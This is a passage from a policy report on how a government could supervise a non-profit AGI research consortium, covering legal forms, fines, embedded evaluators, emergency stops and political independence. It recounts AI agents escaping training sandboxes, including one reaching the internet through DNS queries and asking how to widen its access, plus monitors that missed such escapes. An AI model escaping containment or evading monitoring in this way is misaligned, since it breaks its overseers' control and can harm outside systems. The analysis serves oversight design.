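| Joint Undertaking | EU Council, on a Commission proposal | The EU with states, companies or both | EU staff rules and similar financial rules | EuroHPC: 10 months to start, 32 to control its budget | Return to members | Unlikely: needs a ban on distributions and a supervisor outside the board |
| ERIC | Commission, at the request of states | Member states | Local employment law, own purchasing rules | Often years of negotiation | As the statutes provide | No: non-profit and supervised, but states govern |
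| European XFEL | States by convention, then registration as a German company | Shareholders named by states | Company contracts, public tenders | Several years | Public-benefit purposes, after repayment of capital | Possible, if the shareholders are not governments |
| British charitable company | Any founders | Trustees | Flexible pay, public tenders if mainly publicly funded | Weeks or months | Similar charitable purposes | Yes, with independent trustees and an added AI supervisor |
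| Chinese social service institution | Non-state founders, with official approval | Council and director, alongside a Party organisation | Market-based pay, fairly free purchasing | Up to 60 days after official approval | Similar public-interest purposes | No: independence is doubtful |
| CERN | States by treaty | Council, one vote per state | Own rules | About three years | Shared among member states | No: states govern, and outsiders inspect only by agreement |
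| Intelsat before 2001 | States by treaty, with telecommunications bodies | Mainly votes by investment share | Own staff, competitive contracts | Two years for the interim version, four more for the final one | Investors held shares in its value | No: it paid returns and had no separate supervisor |

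## Dividing decisions between the body and its government supervisor

The legal form determines who appoints the board, but not which decisions the board can make without asking the government. Founders should settle this before the first large training run. Once the consortium has spent a billion dollars on a model, the board will be tempted to treat anything the rules don't cover as allowed, and the supervisor to treat it as forbidden.

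### Seven levers

The table lists the main ways in which a government can influence a research body, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Lever | What the government can see | What it can stop | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law | Evidence that investigators obtain after a complaint or accident | Unlawful conduct, usually through a court | Later behaviour, through damages and penalties |
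| Audit | Records and systems within the audit's terms | Nothing directly | Practices that the body agrees to correct |
| Licence | Required reports, plus inspections | The licensed activity | Safety and security conditions |
| Funding agreement | Spending, milestones and results | Its own payments | Research goals, at signing and renewal |
| Observer or board seat | Board papers and discussions | Nothing alone | Decisions, by persuasion or with one vote |
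| Veto | Each proposal that needs consent | That proposal | Its terms, by refusing until the body amends it |
| Direct instruction | Whatever it asks for | Anything | Anything |

Enforcement under general law is slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but California's attorney general did not sue the company until November, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, is also investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

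The FTC might have no power over the example consortium. The FTC's founding statute covers corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, which leaves out most charities. But in a 1999 case about the California Dental Association, the Supreme Court let the FTC pursue a non-profit that provided substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members. The consortium would probably fall under the FTC only if its four corporate members gained commercially from belonging. Otherwise, a consortium "supervised like a company" could get less supervision than a company does.

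The order in the table is approximate. A funding agreement under which officials approve every project is more intrusive than a licence for one data centre, and a single board seat may give a government less influence than either. A government director has divided loyalties, because Delaware law requires directors to act in the corporation's interest, while the department expects its official to act in the public's. A board observer sees the same papers without this conflict. Both learn of an accident only when the board does, which could be weeks later if the board meets monthly.

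The US government may be able to instruct even a private company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which imagines AGI development under direct government control, cites the Defense Production Act. The Act allows the President to compel companies to accept defence contracts and to direct scarce materials and facilities, perhaps including enough computing power to prevent large training runs elsewhere. Whether the powers go that far is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. No charter can override these powers, so the consortium's independence would always depend partly on the President's restraint.

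### Imec and the Flemish government

The Flemish regional government supervises imec, a chip research centre in Leuven, Belgium, mainly through a funding agreement. The government founded imec in 1984 as a non-profit association, and its board has traditionally included people from industry, the Flemish universities and the regional government. Every few years imec and the government sign an agreement that fixes a grant and sets targets for imec to meet. The government has imec's performance evaluated before it renews the agreement. Officials can therefore change imec's broad goals at each renewal, but imec chooses its own projects in between.

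The government's influence over imec has shrunk along with its share of the budget. Imec depended entirely on government money at first, but by 2024 industry provided 75% of its budget of around $1 billion a year, according to Zhang. At most $250 million is public money, and not all of that is Flemish. A minister who cancelled the grant would hurt imec without closing it. The example consortium would lose $10 billion a year, half its income, if its public funding stopped.

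Founders should not expect to reach imec's position soon. Imec took 40 years to cut its dependence on public money from 100% to 25%. Many chip companies pay for its research, whereas the consortium's private income would come from only four companies. If one of them left, the consortium would lose $2.5 billion a year, at least ten times what governments contribute to imec.

Imec also works in a field where a failed experiment rarely harms anyone outside the building, so the Flemish government has had little reason to approve experiments one by one. It is more sensitive to decide which foreign customers may receive the technology, and Flanders controls this through export licences, under rules separate from the funding agreement. The consortium could copy that separation. Its funder would negotiate research goals every five years, and a different office, with no say over the grant, would decide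 whether a particular model was safe to train.

### Los Alamos and its operators

American national laboratories work under much closer government control. Most are federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which a government sponsor pays for and an outside organisation runs under contract. Under federal procurement rules, a sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor must review the need for the centre before renewing it. The operator sees government plans and data that ordinary contractors do not. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use this access to compete with private companies. The example consortium could hardly meet that condition if its members used its research to improve their own products.

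Triad National Security, which has run Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico since November 2018, is probably the closest American precedent for a non-profit consortium that does dangerous research under government supervision. Its members are the non-profit research organisation Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System. The laboratory designs nuclear weapons. The government owns the site, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, sponsors the laboratory. Triad has little independence, because NNSA sets the programme, has officials on the site and must agree to the choice of laboratory director.

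Triad's original contract ran for five years, with five one-year options, and NNSA valued it at about $2.5 billion a year. The government reimburses Triad's allowable costs and pays a fee, part of which depends on an annual evaluation. The fee is small compared with the budget, but the members can keep it, so NNSA can penalise poor management by reducing it, without cutting the research. If the department paid the example consortium a fee of 1% on the public half of its budget, $100 million a year would depend on good behaviour.

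NNSA used this penalty against Triad's predecessor, a for-profit company called Los Alamos National Security. In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from the laboratory burst in an underground waste repository, which then closed for almost three years. Workers had packed the drum with organic cat litter, which reacted with the waste. NNSA cut the company's fee for the year to about $6 million out of a possible $63 million, and in late 2015 it decided not to extend the contract further. Triad took over more than four and a half years after the accident.

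The change was also only partial. Most of the staff stayed, and the University of California, which had run the laboratory alone from 1943 to 2006, was a member of both the old operator and the new one. Replacing an operator changes the management over several years, so it would be too slow to stop a training run that has gone wrong.

The government can hand the work to another operator only because it owns the laboratory. If the example consortium owned its data centres and models, the department could stop paying but could not transfer the work. The founders could give the department a right to buy the assets after a serious breach. A court should decide whether a breach has occurred, because otherwise a hostile administration could use the clause to seize a laboratory that had done nothing wrong.

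### Applying company fines and thresholds

The Energy Department can fine contractors, including non-profits that run dangerous laboratories, for breaking nuclear safety rules, but Congress capped a non-profit's fines in any year at the fees it receives under its contract that year. Under the same rule, the consortium's maximum fine would be zero unless its funding agreement included such a fee.

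Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. Anthropic's revenue of $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026 would by itself put its maximum fine at almost $1 billion.

The consortium's cap depends on what counts as turnover, which in EU competition law normally means income from selling goods and services. If the public money and the members' contributions were all grants, the consortium might have no turnover, and its cap would be €15 million. At one dollar to the euro, a body with a $20 billion budget spends that in under seven hours. If the members' $10 billion counted as payment for services, the cap would be $300 million. If the government were also buying research under a contract, the cap would be $600 million, or 11 days'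 spending.

Even the largest of these fines would deter a non-profit less than they would deter a company. When a company pays a fine, its shareholders lose money, and they can punish the managers. A non-profit would be paying with money meant for research, and because federal rules generally forbid recipients to pay fines out of grants, its members would have to pay instead. They might press the director to be more careful, or they might accept paying $150 million each to finish first.

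The Commission's other powers would matter more. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But these powers apply to models on the EU market. If the consortium trained a model in Nevada and used it only for its own research, the Commission would probably have no legal grounds to act, however dangerous the training had been.

California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Illinois uses the same threshold. Neither threshold was designed with grants in mind. American non-profits normally report grants and contributions as revenue. If the laws count them the same way, the consortium's $20 billion a year would be 40 times the threshold. But a court could read "revenue" as income from sales and conclude that the consortium had none.

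California also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning organisations that control the developer, are controlled by it or share a parent with it. This would cover a laboratory controlled by one large company, but probably not the example consortium, since none of the four developers could control it alone.

Whether the consortium meets the revenue test could depend on how it receives public money. In the lawful version of its founding, the members incorporate by themselves and later win a research contract. Contract payments would ordinarily count as revenue, and 5% of the public half of its funding would be enough to reach $500 million. A body that received only grants could reasonably argue that it was exempt. Legislators should therefore replace or supplement the revenue test with one based on annual spending on computing power, which would cover a rich non-profit but still exempt a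 university department.

### Outside supervisors in 2026

No American agency licenses the training of frontier models. AI companies have instead accepted several voluntary arrangements, which differ in how much they let outsiders see, but none gives an outsider the power to stop a training run.

The six companies that signed the White House accord now have a timetable for carrying it out. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House said that each company would form an internal monitoring team and hire its own external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

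The companies have also accepted some government testing. In June, OpenAI agreed to let the government review models before release, under a voluntary executive order (Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). But a review just before release comes too late to prevent accidents during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents that carried it out were at a much earlier stage. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo sells evaluation services and would benefit from more demand, but the September incident supports its argument because it happened during a training run.

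In late September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the working name of the industry's own standards body, which was then still a plan. Hassabis wants it to be funded mostly by the industry and to have enough computing power and skilled staff for large-scale tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Meta may never join, since Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

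The comparison with FINRA, the brokers' regulator, leaves out that FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires almost every broker who deals with the public to belong to it. A broker that FINRA expels therefore generally has to stop trading, whereas an AI company that left a voluntary authority could keep training models. The authority would also be an odd supervisor for the example consortium, because the companies that founded the authority might be members of the consortium and would then be setting the standards for their own laboratory.

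Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company for months, have made the most progress. Anthropic announced in October that METR, a non-profit evaluator, had begun work there. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to without revealing the redacted material.

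This clearly improves on what METR had accepted a few months earlier. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical part of a risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

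OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

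Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The terms are narrower, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen access over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme breaks Altman's promise.

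The restriction on conversations matters more than the missing documents. An evaluator who does not know about a problem cannot ask for the right document, and a worried engineer might not speak up if the employer will hear about it first. The consortium's licence should let inspectors speak to any employee in private.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. OpenAI's September incident shows how this could work. In its safety case for the run, the company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. An evaluator could have spent a day trying to get a message out of that environment. The agent later reached the internet through the domain name system, which translates web addresses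 into numbers. If the evaluator had tried that route, it would have disproved the first assumption before the agent did.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sensibly says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but the company still chooses them. The example consortium could let its supervising department choose its evaluators and pay them from a fixed levy, so that the consortium could not replace an evaluator it was unhappy with. A levy of 0.5% of the consortium's budget would raise $100 million a year.

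### Capability thresholds

Even well-informed inspectors need a rule for when to intervene. OpenAI proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. At OpenAI's first capability threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that its more capable models are harder to monitor.

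To calculate perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure, researchers take a text the model has not seen and record the probability that the model gave in advance to each word that actually came next. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen evenly among four words each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time, although competitors could learn from it.

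Perplexity is attractive as a legal limit because it is a single number that developers can estimate before a run from the results of smaller runs. But two developers' figures are comparable only if they use the same text and divide it into words the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make an agent much better at long tasks, such as breaking into computers, without lowering its perplexity. And a developer that wanted to avoid crossing a threshold would benefit from a worse score, so the supervisor would have to measure perplexity itself, using a text the developer had never seen. OpenAI itself says that perplexity should be used "alongside other evaluations".

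*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* combines three triggers for reporting: a regular date such as the end of each quarter, a set increase in effective computing power, and the appearance of any capability on an agreed list. Effective computing power includes gains from better algorithms as well as from more chips. When the paper appeared in 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective computing power, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If the example consortium increased its effective computing power a hundredfold, it would report six times under OpenAI's rule, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's.

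The paper also recommends that developers report a capability well before it becomes dangerous enough to require a pause. This is good advice for the consortium, because if the same test result triggered both the report and the pause, researchers would have a strong reason to find fault with the test.

### Who would decide what

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would require technical staff to present a safety case before the main training phase, after it, before people inside the laboratory start using the model, and whenever the model receives new permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the next step is safe. Work could continue only if a supermajority of a board of technical experts approved. The paper bases this board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of nuclear weapons sites including Los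 Alamos. The nuclear board has up to five members, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and at most three may belong to the same party. The AGI board could forbid a run, while the nuclear board can only recommend changes.

The example consortium cannot simply copy this, because the nine directors on its board hire the managers, raise the money and want the research to succeed. If they alone judged the safety cases, the consortium would be supervising itself. The expert board should therefore belong to the supervising department. The consortium's directors should decide first, and under a two-thirds rule, six of the nine would have to approve a safety case before the department saw it.

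| Decision | The consortium | The supervising department | If they disagree or the department does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | The board adopts it | Sees it; a separate agency pays the public half | The board's budget stands |
| Director | The board appoints and dismisses | Can object within 30 days, only on security or integrity grounds | Silence counts as consent; a court can review an objection |
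| Training run below the threshold | The director approves | Receives notice | The run goes ahead |
| Training run above the threshold | Two-thirds of the board approve the safety case | The expert board approves or refuses within 30 days | No run |
| Internal use, new permissions and release | Two-thirds of the board for a new model, the director for small extensions | The expert board approves the first use at each capability level | No use or release |
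| Security | The director runs it | Sets the minimum and tests it | The stricter measure applies |
| Emergency stop | Any member of the technical staff | Any resident inspector | The run stays stopped until both agree to restart |

The effect of the department not responding has to depend on the decision. Zhang found that Natcast could not proceed with its research agenda, awards or laboratories in 2025 because the Commerce Department's leaders did not give the necessary approvals. A department should not be able to leave the consortium without a director by not responding. But silence cannot count as consent to a dangerous training run, because an overworked supervisor would then approve runs by accident. For such runs, the consortium needs a right to ask a court to order the department to decide, but not to order it to approve.

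The main drawback is delay. If the department took its full 30 days at each of four checkpoints, the consortium would spend 120 days waiting on each model. Inspectors who followed the work from the beginning could finish sooner, since they would have read most of the evidence before the formal request. Small extensions of a model's permissions should need only a notice, because there may be hundreds of them a year.

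A more basic objection is that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for systems far beyond today's. The paper acknowledges this and concludes that a careful project would probably have to pause. An honest supervisor might then refuse every training run above some threshold for years. The founders should tell members and funders this from the start, since a company that pays $2.5 billion a year will otherwise expect a steady supply of new models.

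### Security of the model weights

The government can help most with security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites RAND research finding that, without government help, a developer may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Intelligence agencies know who is trying to steal them, and they can vet employees in ways that a private employer cannot.

Some of the most useful protections are simple, such as limiting the speed of the data centre's outgoing connection. The weights of a model with two trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying them out at one megabyte a second would take about 23 days, which gives the security staff a good chance of noticing. The developer can also keep the weights on machines with no internet connection and require two people to approve any access to them. A department can hire attackers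 to test these measures without running the laboratory's security itself.

Vetting is harder to separate from control. If researchers need a security clearance to work and the department decides who gets one, it can in effect dismiss any researcher by withdrawing theirs. The consortium could require clearances only for the few hundred people with access to the weights or the most dangerous results, and leave other posts open to people without one. It would also need to let researchers appeal clearance decisions to someone outside the department.

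Supervision adds some risk, because every inspector is another person whom a foreign service could bribe or blackmail. Anthropic withheld the architecture of its models from METR partly because of this concern and partly to protect commercial secrets. Inspectors should work on the consortium's machines inside its buildings, under the same rules as its own staff. They need to run tests on the weights but have no reason to take a copy.

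### The September pause as a test

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. The agent was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. After its searches failed, it found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through the domain name system. It tested this by asking for the capital of France, got the right answer, and then sent 18 more questions, including some about how to gain wider internet access.

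OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a reviewer began examining it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether it should stop at all. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports. Nearly 2 hours and 50 minutes passed between the agent's first contact and the stop. OpenAI's wider pause of its most capable models came some days later.

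The table estimates how the same incident would have gone under other arrangements. The last two rows assume the alert worked as it did in September, and the inspector's row allows ten minutes for a decision.

| Arrangement | Who outside would have known, and when | Who could have ordered the stop | Time from first contact to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | The public, within a week, when OpenAI reported it | OpenAI only | Nearly 2 hours 50 minutes |
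| General law | Prosecutors, after the report | OpenAI, or later a court | No faster |
| The accord's outside auditor | The auditor, at its next review | OpenAI only | No faster |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator, perhaps the same day | OpenAI only, perhaps on the evaluator's advice | Possibly faster |
| Resident inspector who receives all alerts | The inspector, along with the reviewer | The reviewer or the inspector | About 28 minutes |
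| Automatic stop that works | The inspector, along with the reviewer | Nobody needs to | About 15 minutes |

OpenAI already had the authority to stop the run, so a government veto over training would have made little difference that day. A clear rule would have helped more. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that any member of the technical staff be able to halt a run immediately by telling a designated colleague to stop it. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt would explain it to the internal compliance and risk teams within an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve any extension of the pause. The President could order a stop through the same colleague.

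Nervous or disloyal employees might stop runs for no good reason. The example consortium could bear the cost if the stops were short. Its budget of $20 billion a year is about $2.3 million an hour, so leaving the whole laboratory idle for an hour every week would cost $119 million a year, or 0.6% of the budget. Long stops can cost much more. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos suspended almost all work there, partly because two computer disks with classified data seemed to be missing. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. Some of the work did not resume for months, and estimates of the cost ran as high as $370 million.

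Fast communication with the government is possible too. In 1959, the United States set up a system for urgent intelligence warnings, and within a year the time for a warning to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department now practises delivering such messages in under ten minutes. The consortium and its supervisor could hold similar drills, with false alerts at night and at weekends.

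But a fast response to alerts doesn't help when no alert is raised. OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through the same route, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them. The system had sometimes classed an attempt as a failure because the agent did not get the information it was looking for, even though the request had left the closed environment. An inspector relying on the same monitoring would also have missed these cases. In a separate incident on 18 June, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later and told the Australian government after another 30 days.

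The department should therefore run its own detection, for example by using equipment that the consortium cannot alter to record all traffic leaving the data centre. It should also require the consortium to report any escape within an hour of discovering it. Neither measure gives officials a say in the research.

Under OpenAI's arrangements, restarting training was the decision most clearly left to the company. It improved its security and resumed training after the July attack, but the September escape showed that the improvements had been insufficient (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Under the rules in the decision table, the consortium would have had to convince the department's experts before each restart. To keep the department from using a stop as a disguised closure, an inspector's order to stop a run should lapse after three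 days unless the expert board confirms it with written reasons. The consortium could challenge those reasons in court, but the run would stay stopped during the judge's review.

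## Protecting the body's independence when the government changes

A division of powers protects the consortium only while officials respect it. A new government that dislikes the arrangement can bypass it in four ways. It can replace the board with people who will do as it asks, cut off funding, declare the founding documents void, as Lutnick did with Natcast, or threaten one of these steps until the board complies. Threats are the easiest option for the government and usually leave a court nothing to review.

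### Dismissing the board: the US Institute of Peace

Congress created the US Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent non-profit corporation to help resolve conflicts abroad. Three of its fifteen directors hold their seats because of their posts: the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and the president of the National Defense University. The President appoints the other twelve with the Senate's consent, and the statute restricts his power to remove them.

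On 19 February 2025 President Trump ordered the United States Institute of Peace to shrink to the minimum required by law. On 14 March he dismissed its appointed directors without claiming any of the statutory grounds for removal, and the three remaining officials then replaced the Institute's president, according to the federal appeals court's order in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (D.C. Circuit, 2025). Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group then led by Elon Musk, failed to get into the headquarters at first and returned with the FBI and city police. They dismissed most of the workforce by email on a Friday night and handed the building to the government's property agency that weekend, according to ABC News' *Appeals court puts peace institute back in Trump administration hands*.

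Five of the directors sued. In March 2025 the judge, Beryl Howell, could not yet tell what kind of body the Institute was, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* reproduces her reasoning. The statute calls the Institute an independent non-profit, and for most purposes its employees are not federal employees. But the President appoints its leaders, cabinet members sit on its board, it gives grants from public funds, and it answers freedom-of-information requests as agencies do. On 19 May Howell ruled for the directors. She accepted that the Institute was part of the government in the constitutional sense but held that it was outside the executive branch, so Trump had no authority to take it over and everything his appointees had done was void.

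The directors had the building back for about five weeks. On 27 June the appeals court suspended the judge's ruling because it expected the government to win the appeal. The court thought the Institute exercised executive power when it brokered talks between armed groups. It thought the same of the stipends and training the Institute gave to foreigners, which it saw as a way of gaining influence for the United States.

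That order rested only on a prediction about the appeal, but it gave the administration control of the Institute while the case continued. The court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a related case. In December 2025 the administration bolted Trump's name to the building, and in September 2026 the ousted directors asked the court to stop it from carving the name into the façade, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit by ‘Emergency’ Bid to Keep Name Off New Landmark*. On 30 September the court temporarily forbade the carving, with a further hearing due in November, as The New Republic's *Trump Denied Another Chance to Carve Name Into Something* reports. More than eighteen months after their dismissal, the directors had not regained control of the Institute.

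### Stopping the money: the Corporation for Public Broadcasting

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) distributed federal money to American public radio and television stations. Under the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967, CPB is not a government agency, but the President appoints its directors for six-year terms.

On 28 April 2025 Trump emailed three of the five sitting directors that he had dismissed them. CPB sued the next day. It also changed its bylaws so that nobody, including the President, could remove a director unless two-thirds of the other directors agreed. In June a federal judge denied CPB a preliminary injunction, but the three directors kept attending meetings and voting. In July the Justice Department sued to remove them.

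Congress then made the dispute almost irrelevant by withdrawing CPB's funding. It had long funded CPB two years in advance so that broadcasters would not have to worry about each year's budget, and it had already approved $535 million for each of the next two years. In July 2025 it cancelled both amounts, $1.07 billion in all, by 51 votes to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House. CPB announced on 1 August that it would wind down, and most of its staff left at the end of September. In January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it, partly because people who wanted to use its name might have taken it over if it had been left dormant.

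The directors had kept their seats long enough to control how the organisation closed, but they could not keep it open. Because Congress had withdrawn the money by law, they had no serious legal case against the cut.

### Threatening both: the Alan Turing Institute

Ministers cannot dismiss the trustees of the Alan Turing Institute, because it is a charity. A public research council provides much of its money and in 2024 awarded it a five-year grant of £100 million. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to its chair that the institute should concentrate on defence, national security and Britain's own AI capabilities. He wanted leaders suited to that role and indicated that the government might review the institute's longer-term funding the following year.

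Kyle had not dismissed anyone or withdrawn any money, but the institute said it would do more work on defence and security. In August a group of employees complained to the Charity Commission that the institute could collapse if the government carried out the threat. They also accused the trustees of failing in their legal duties. On 4 September the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she would step down. Kyle moved to another ministry the next day.

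The Commission said in August that it was assessing the complaint to see whether it had a role. It can ask whether trustees have managed a charity properly and used their own judgement, but it cannot order a government to keep funding the charity or forbid it to attach conditions. Trustees who change a charity's programme to save its main grant may well be doing their duty. The charity's legal independence therefore gave its trustees the right to refuse Kyle, but no income to replace the grant if they lost it by refusing.

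### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

The Institute of Peace had to wait for a case about the FTC. The FTC's five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains. The President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities.

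On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to him, and he must be able to remove them at will. The ruling overturned whatever remained of a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when designing dozens of independent commissions.

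The Court upheld similar protections for Federal Reserve governors on the same day because of the central bank's distinct history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Others are now trying to use that exception. In November, two dismissed members of the board that regulates credit unions argued before the D.C. Circuit about how closely their agency resembles the Federal Reserve, according to Foretek's *DC Circ. Weighs Fed-Like Shield For Fired NCUA Members* (2026). An AGI laboratory would have a much weaker claim because, unlike the Federal Reserve, it has no predecessor from the 1790s.

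For the example consortium, the outcome depends on who appoints the directors and whether the body exercises executive power. The Court's clearest examples of executive power are making binding rules, deciding cases against private parties and suing in the government's name, none of which a laboratory does. The Court also mentioned that Congress has chartered the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, and that nobody thinks they wield executive power.

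But the Court declined to define the limits of that power, and the appeals court had earlier found that the Institute of Peace exercised it through its stipends and training programmes. If Congress created the consortium to keep the United States ahead in AGI, and the consortium negotiated safety rules with foreign laboratories, a government lawyer could make much the same argument.

| Who is on the board | Likely legal position | Can the President dismiss them? |
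|---|---|---|
| Five of nine directors appointed by the President, in a body that Congress created for public ends | Part of the government under *Lebron* | Probably, if the body exercises executive power; otherwise unsettled |
| Four appointed by the President, five by the members | Outside the *Lebron* rule | Perhaps his own four, but not the majority |
| All nine chosen by the members | Private | No |
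| Experts in the supervising department who approve training runs | Part of the executive branch | Yes, at will |

The last row weakens the division of powers proposed for the consortium. Experts who can forbid a private laboratory to train a model clearly exercise executive power. A president who wanted a training run to go ahead could dismiss the experts who had refused it and look for others more willing to approve it. Fixed terms and party limits would not prevent this.

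Congress can still slow a president's attempt to take control of the expert board. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or more than a simple majority of votes. If the board had five members and needed four present, a president who dismissed two would have to get at least one replacement through the Senate before the board could approve anything. Until then, the consortium could not start any large training run, because a missing answer counts as a refusal. This would not reduce safety, but it would let a hostile president halt the laboratory's main work by dismissing two members.

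### Which safeguards held

Staggered terms failed at the FTC and gave CPB little help. They slow down a government that waits for seats to become vacant, but not one that can dismiss the sitting directors on its first day. If the government appointed all nine of the consortium's directors for six years, with three seats falling vacant every two years, a new president could fill three seats soon after taking office and three more two years later, gaining a majority halfway through one term without dismissing anyone. With nine-year terms and one vacancy a year, a president who dismissed no one could fill only four seats in four years.

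Having the members appoint the directors is the best protection against dismissal, because the president then has no appointees to dismiss. None of the three cases tested this fully, though the Turing's trustees kept their seats. A government could still put pressure on the members. The four developers sell to federal agencies and need permits for their data centres, and the universities depend on federal research grants, so an official could let them know which directors were unwelcome. Founders could reduce this danger by giving directors fixed terms and barring members from recalling their appointees before those terms end.

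To replace the public half of its budget, $10 billion a year, the consortium would need an endowment of $250 billion if it spent 4% of it annually. That is more than four times the endowment of Harvard, the richest university. A reserve is more realistic. By setting aside 5% of its budget, the consortium would save $1 billion a year, and after ten years it could go without public money for one year. That would at least let the board resist a threat to withdraw funding and look for other funders before it had to dismiss researchers.

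The reserve must also be out of reach of anyone who takes over the board. According to the ousted directors' motion, private donors had paid for most of the Institute of Peace's headquarters, but the officials who took over the board gave the building away. The consortium's founders could put the reserve in a separate charity that has its own trustees and may pay only for work within the original charter.

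Multi-year funding failed in both cases that relied on it. Congress took back CPB's money before the years it was meant to cover, and the Turing's five-year grant was little more than a year old when Kyle raised the question of later funding. The next government may not keep a promise of future money. Money already paid is much safer, so founders should prefer two years of funding paid at the start to five years of promised funding. However, a legislature may reasonably be reluctant to pay $20 billion before it has seen any results.

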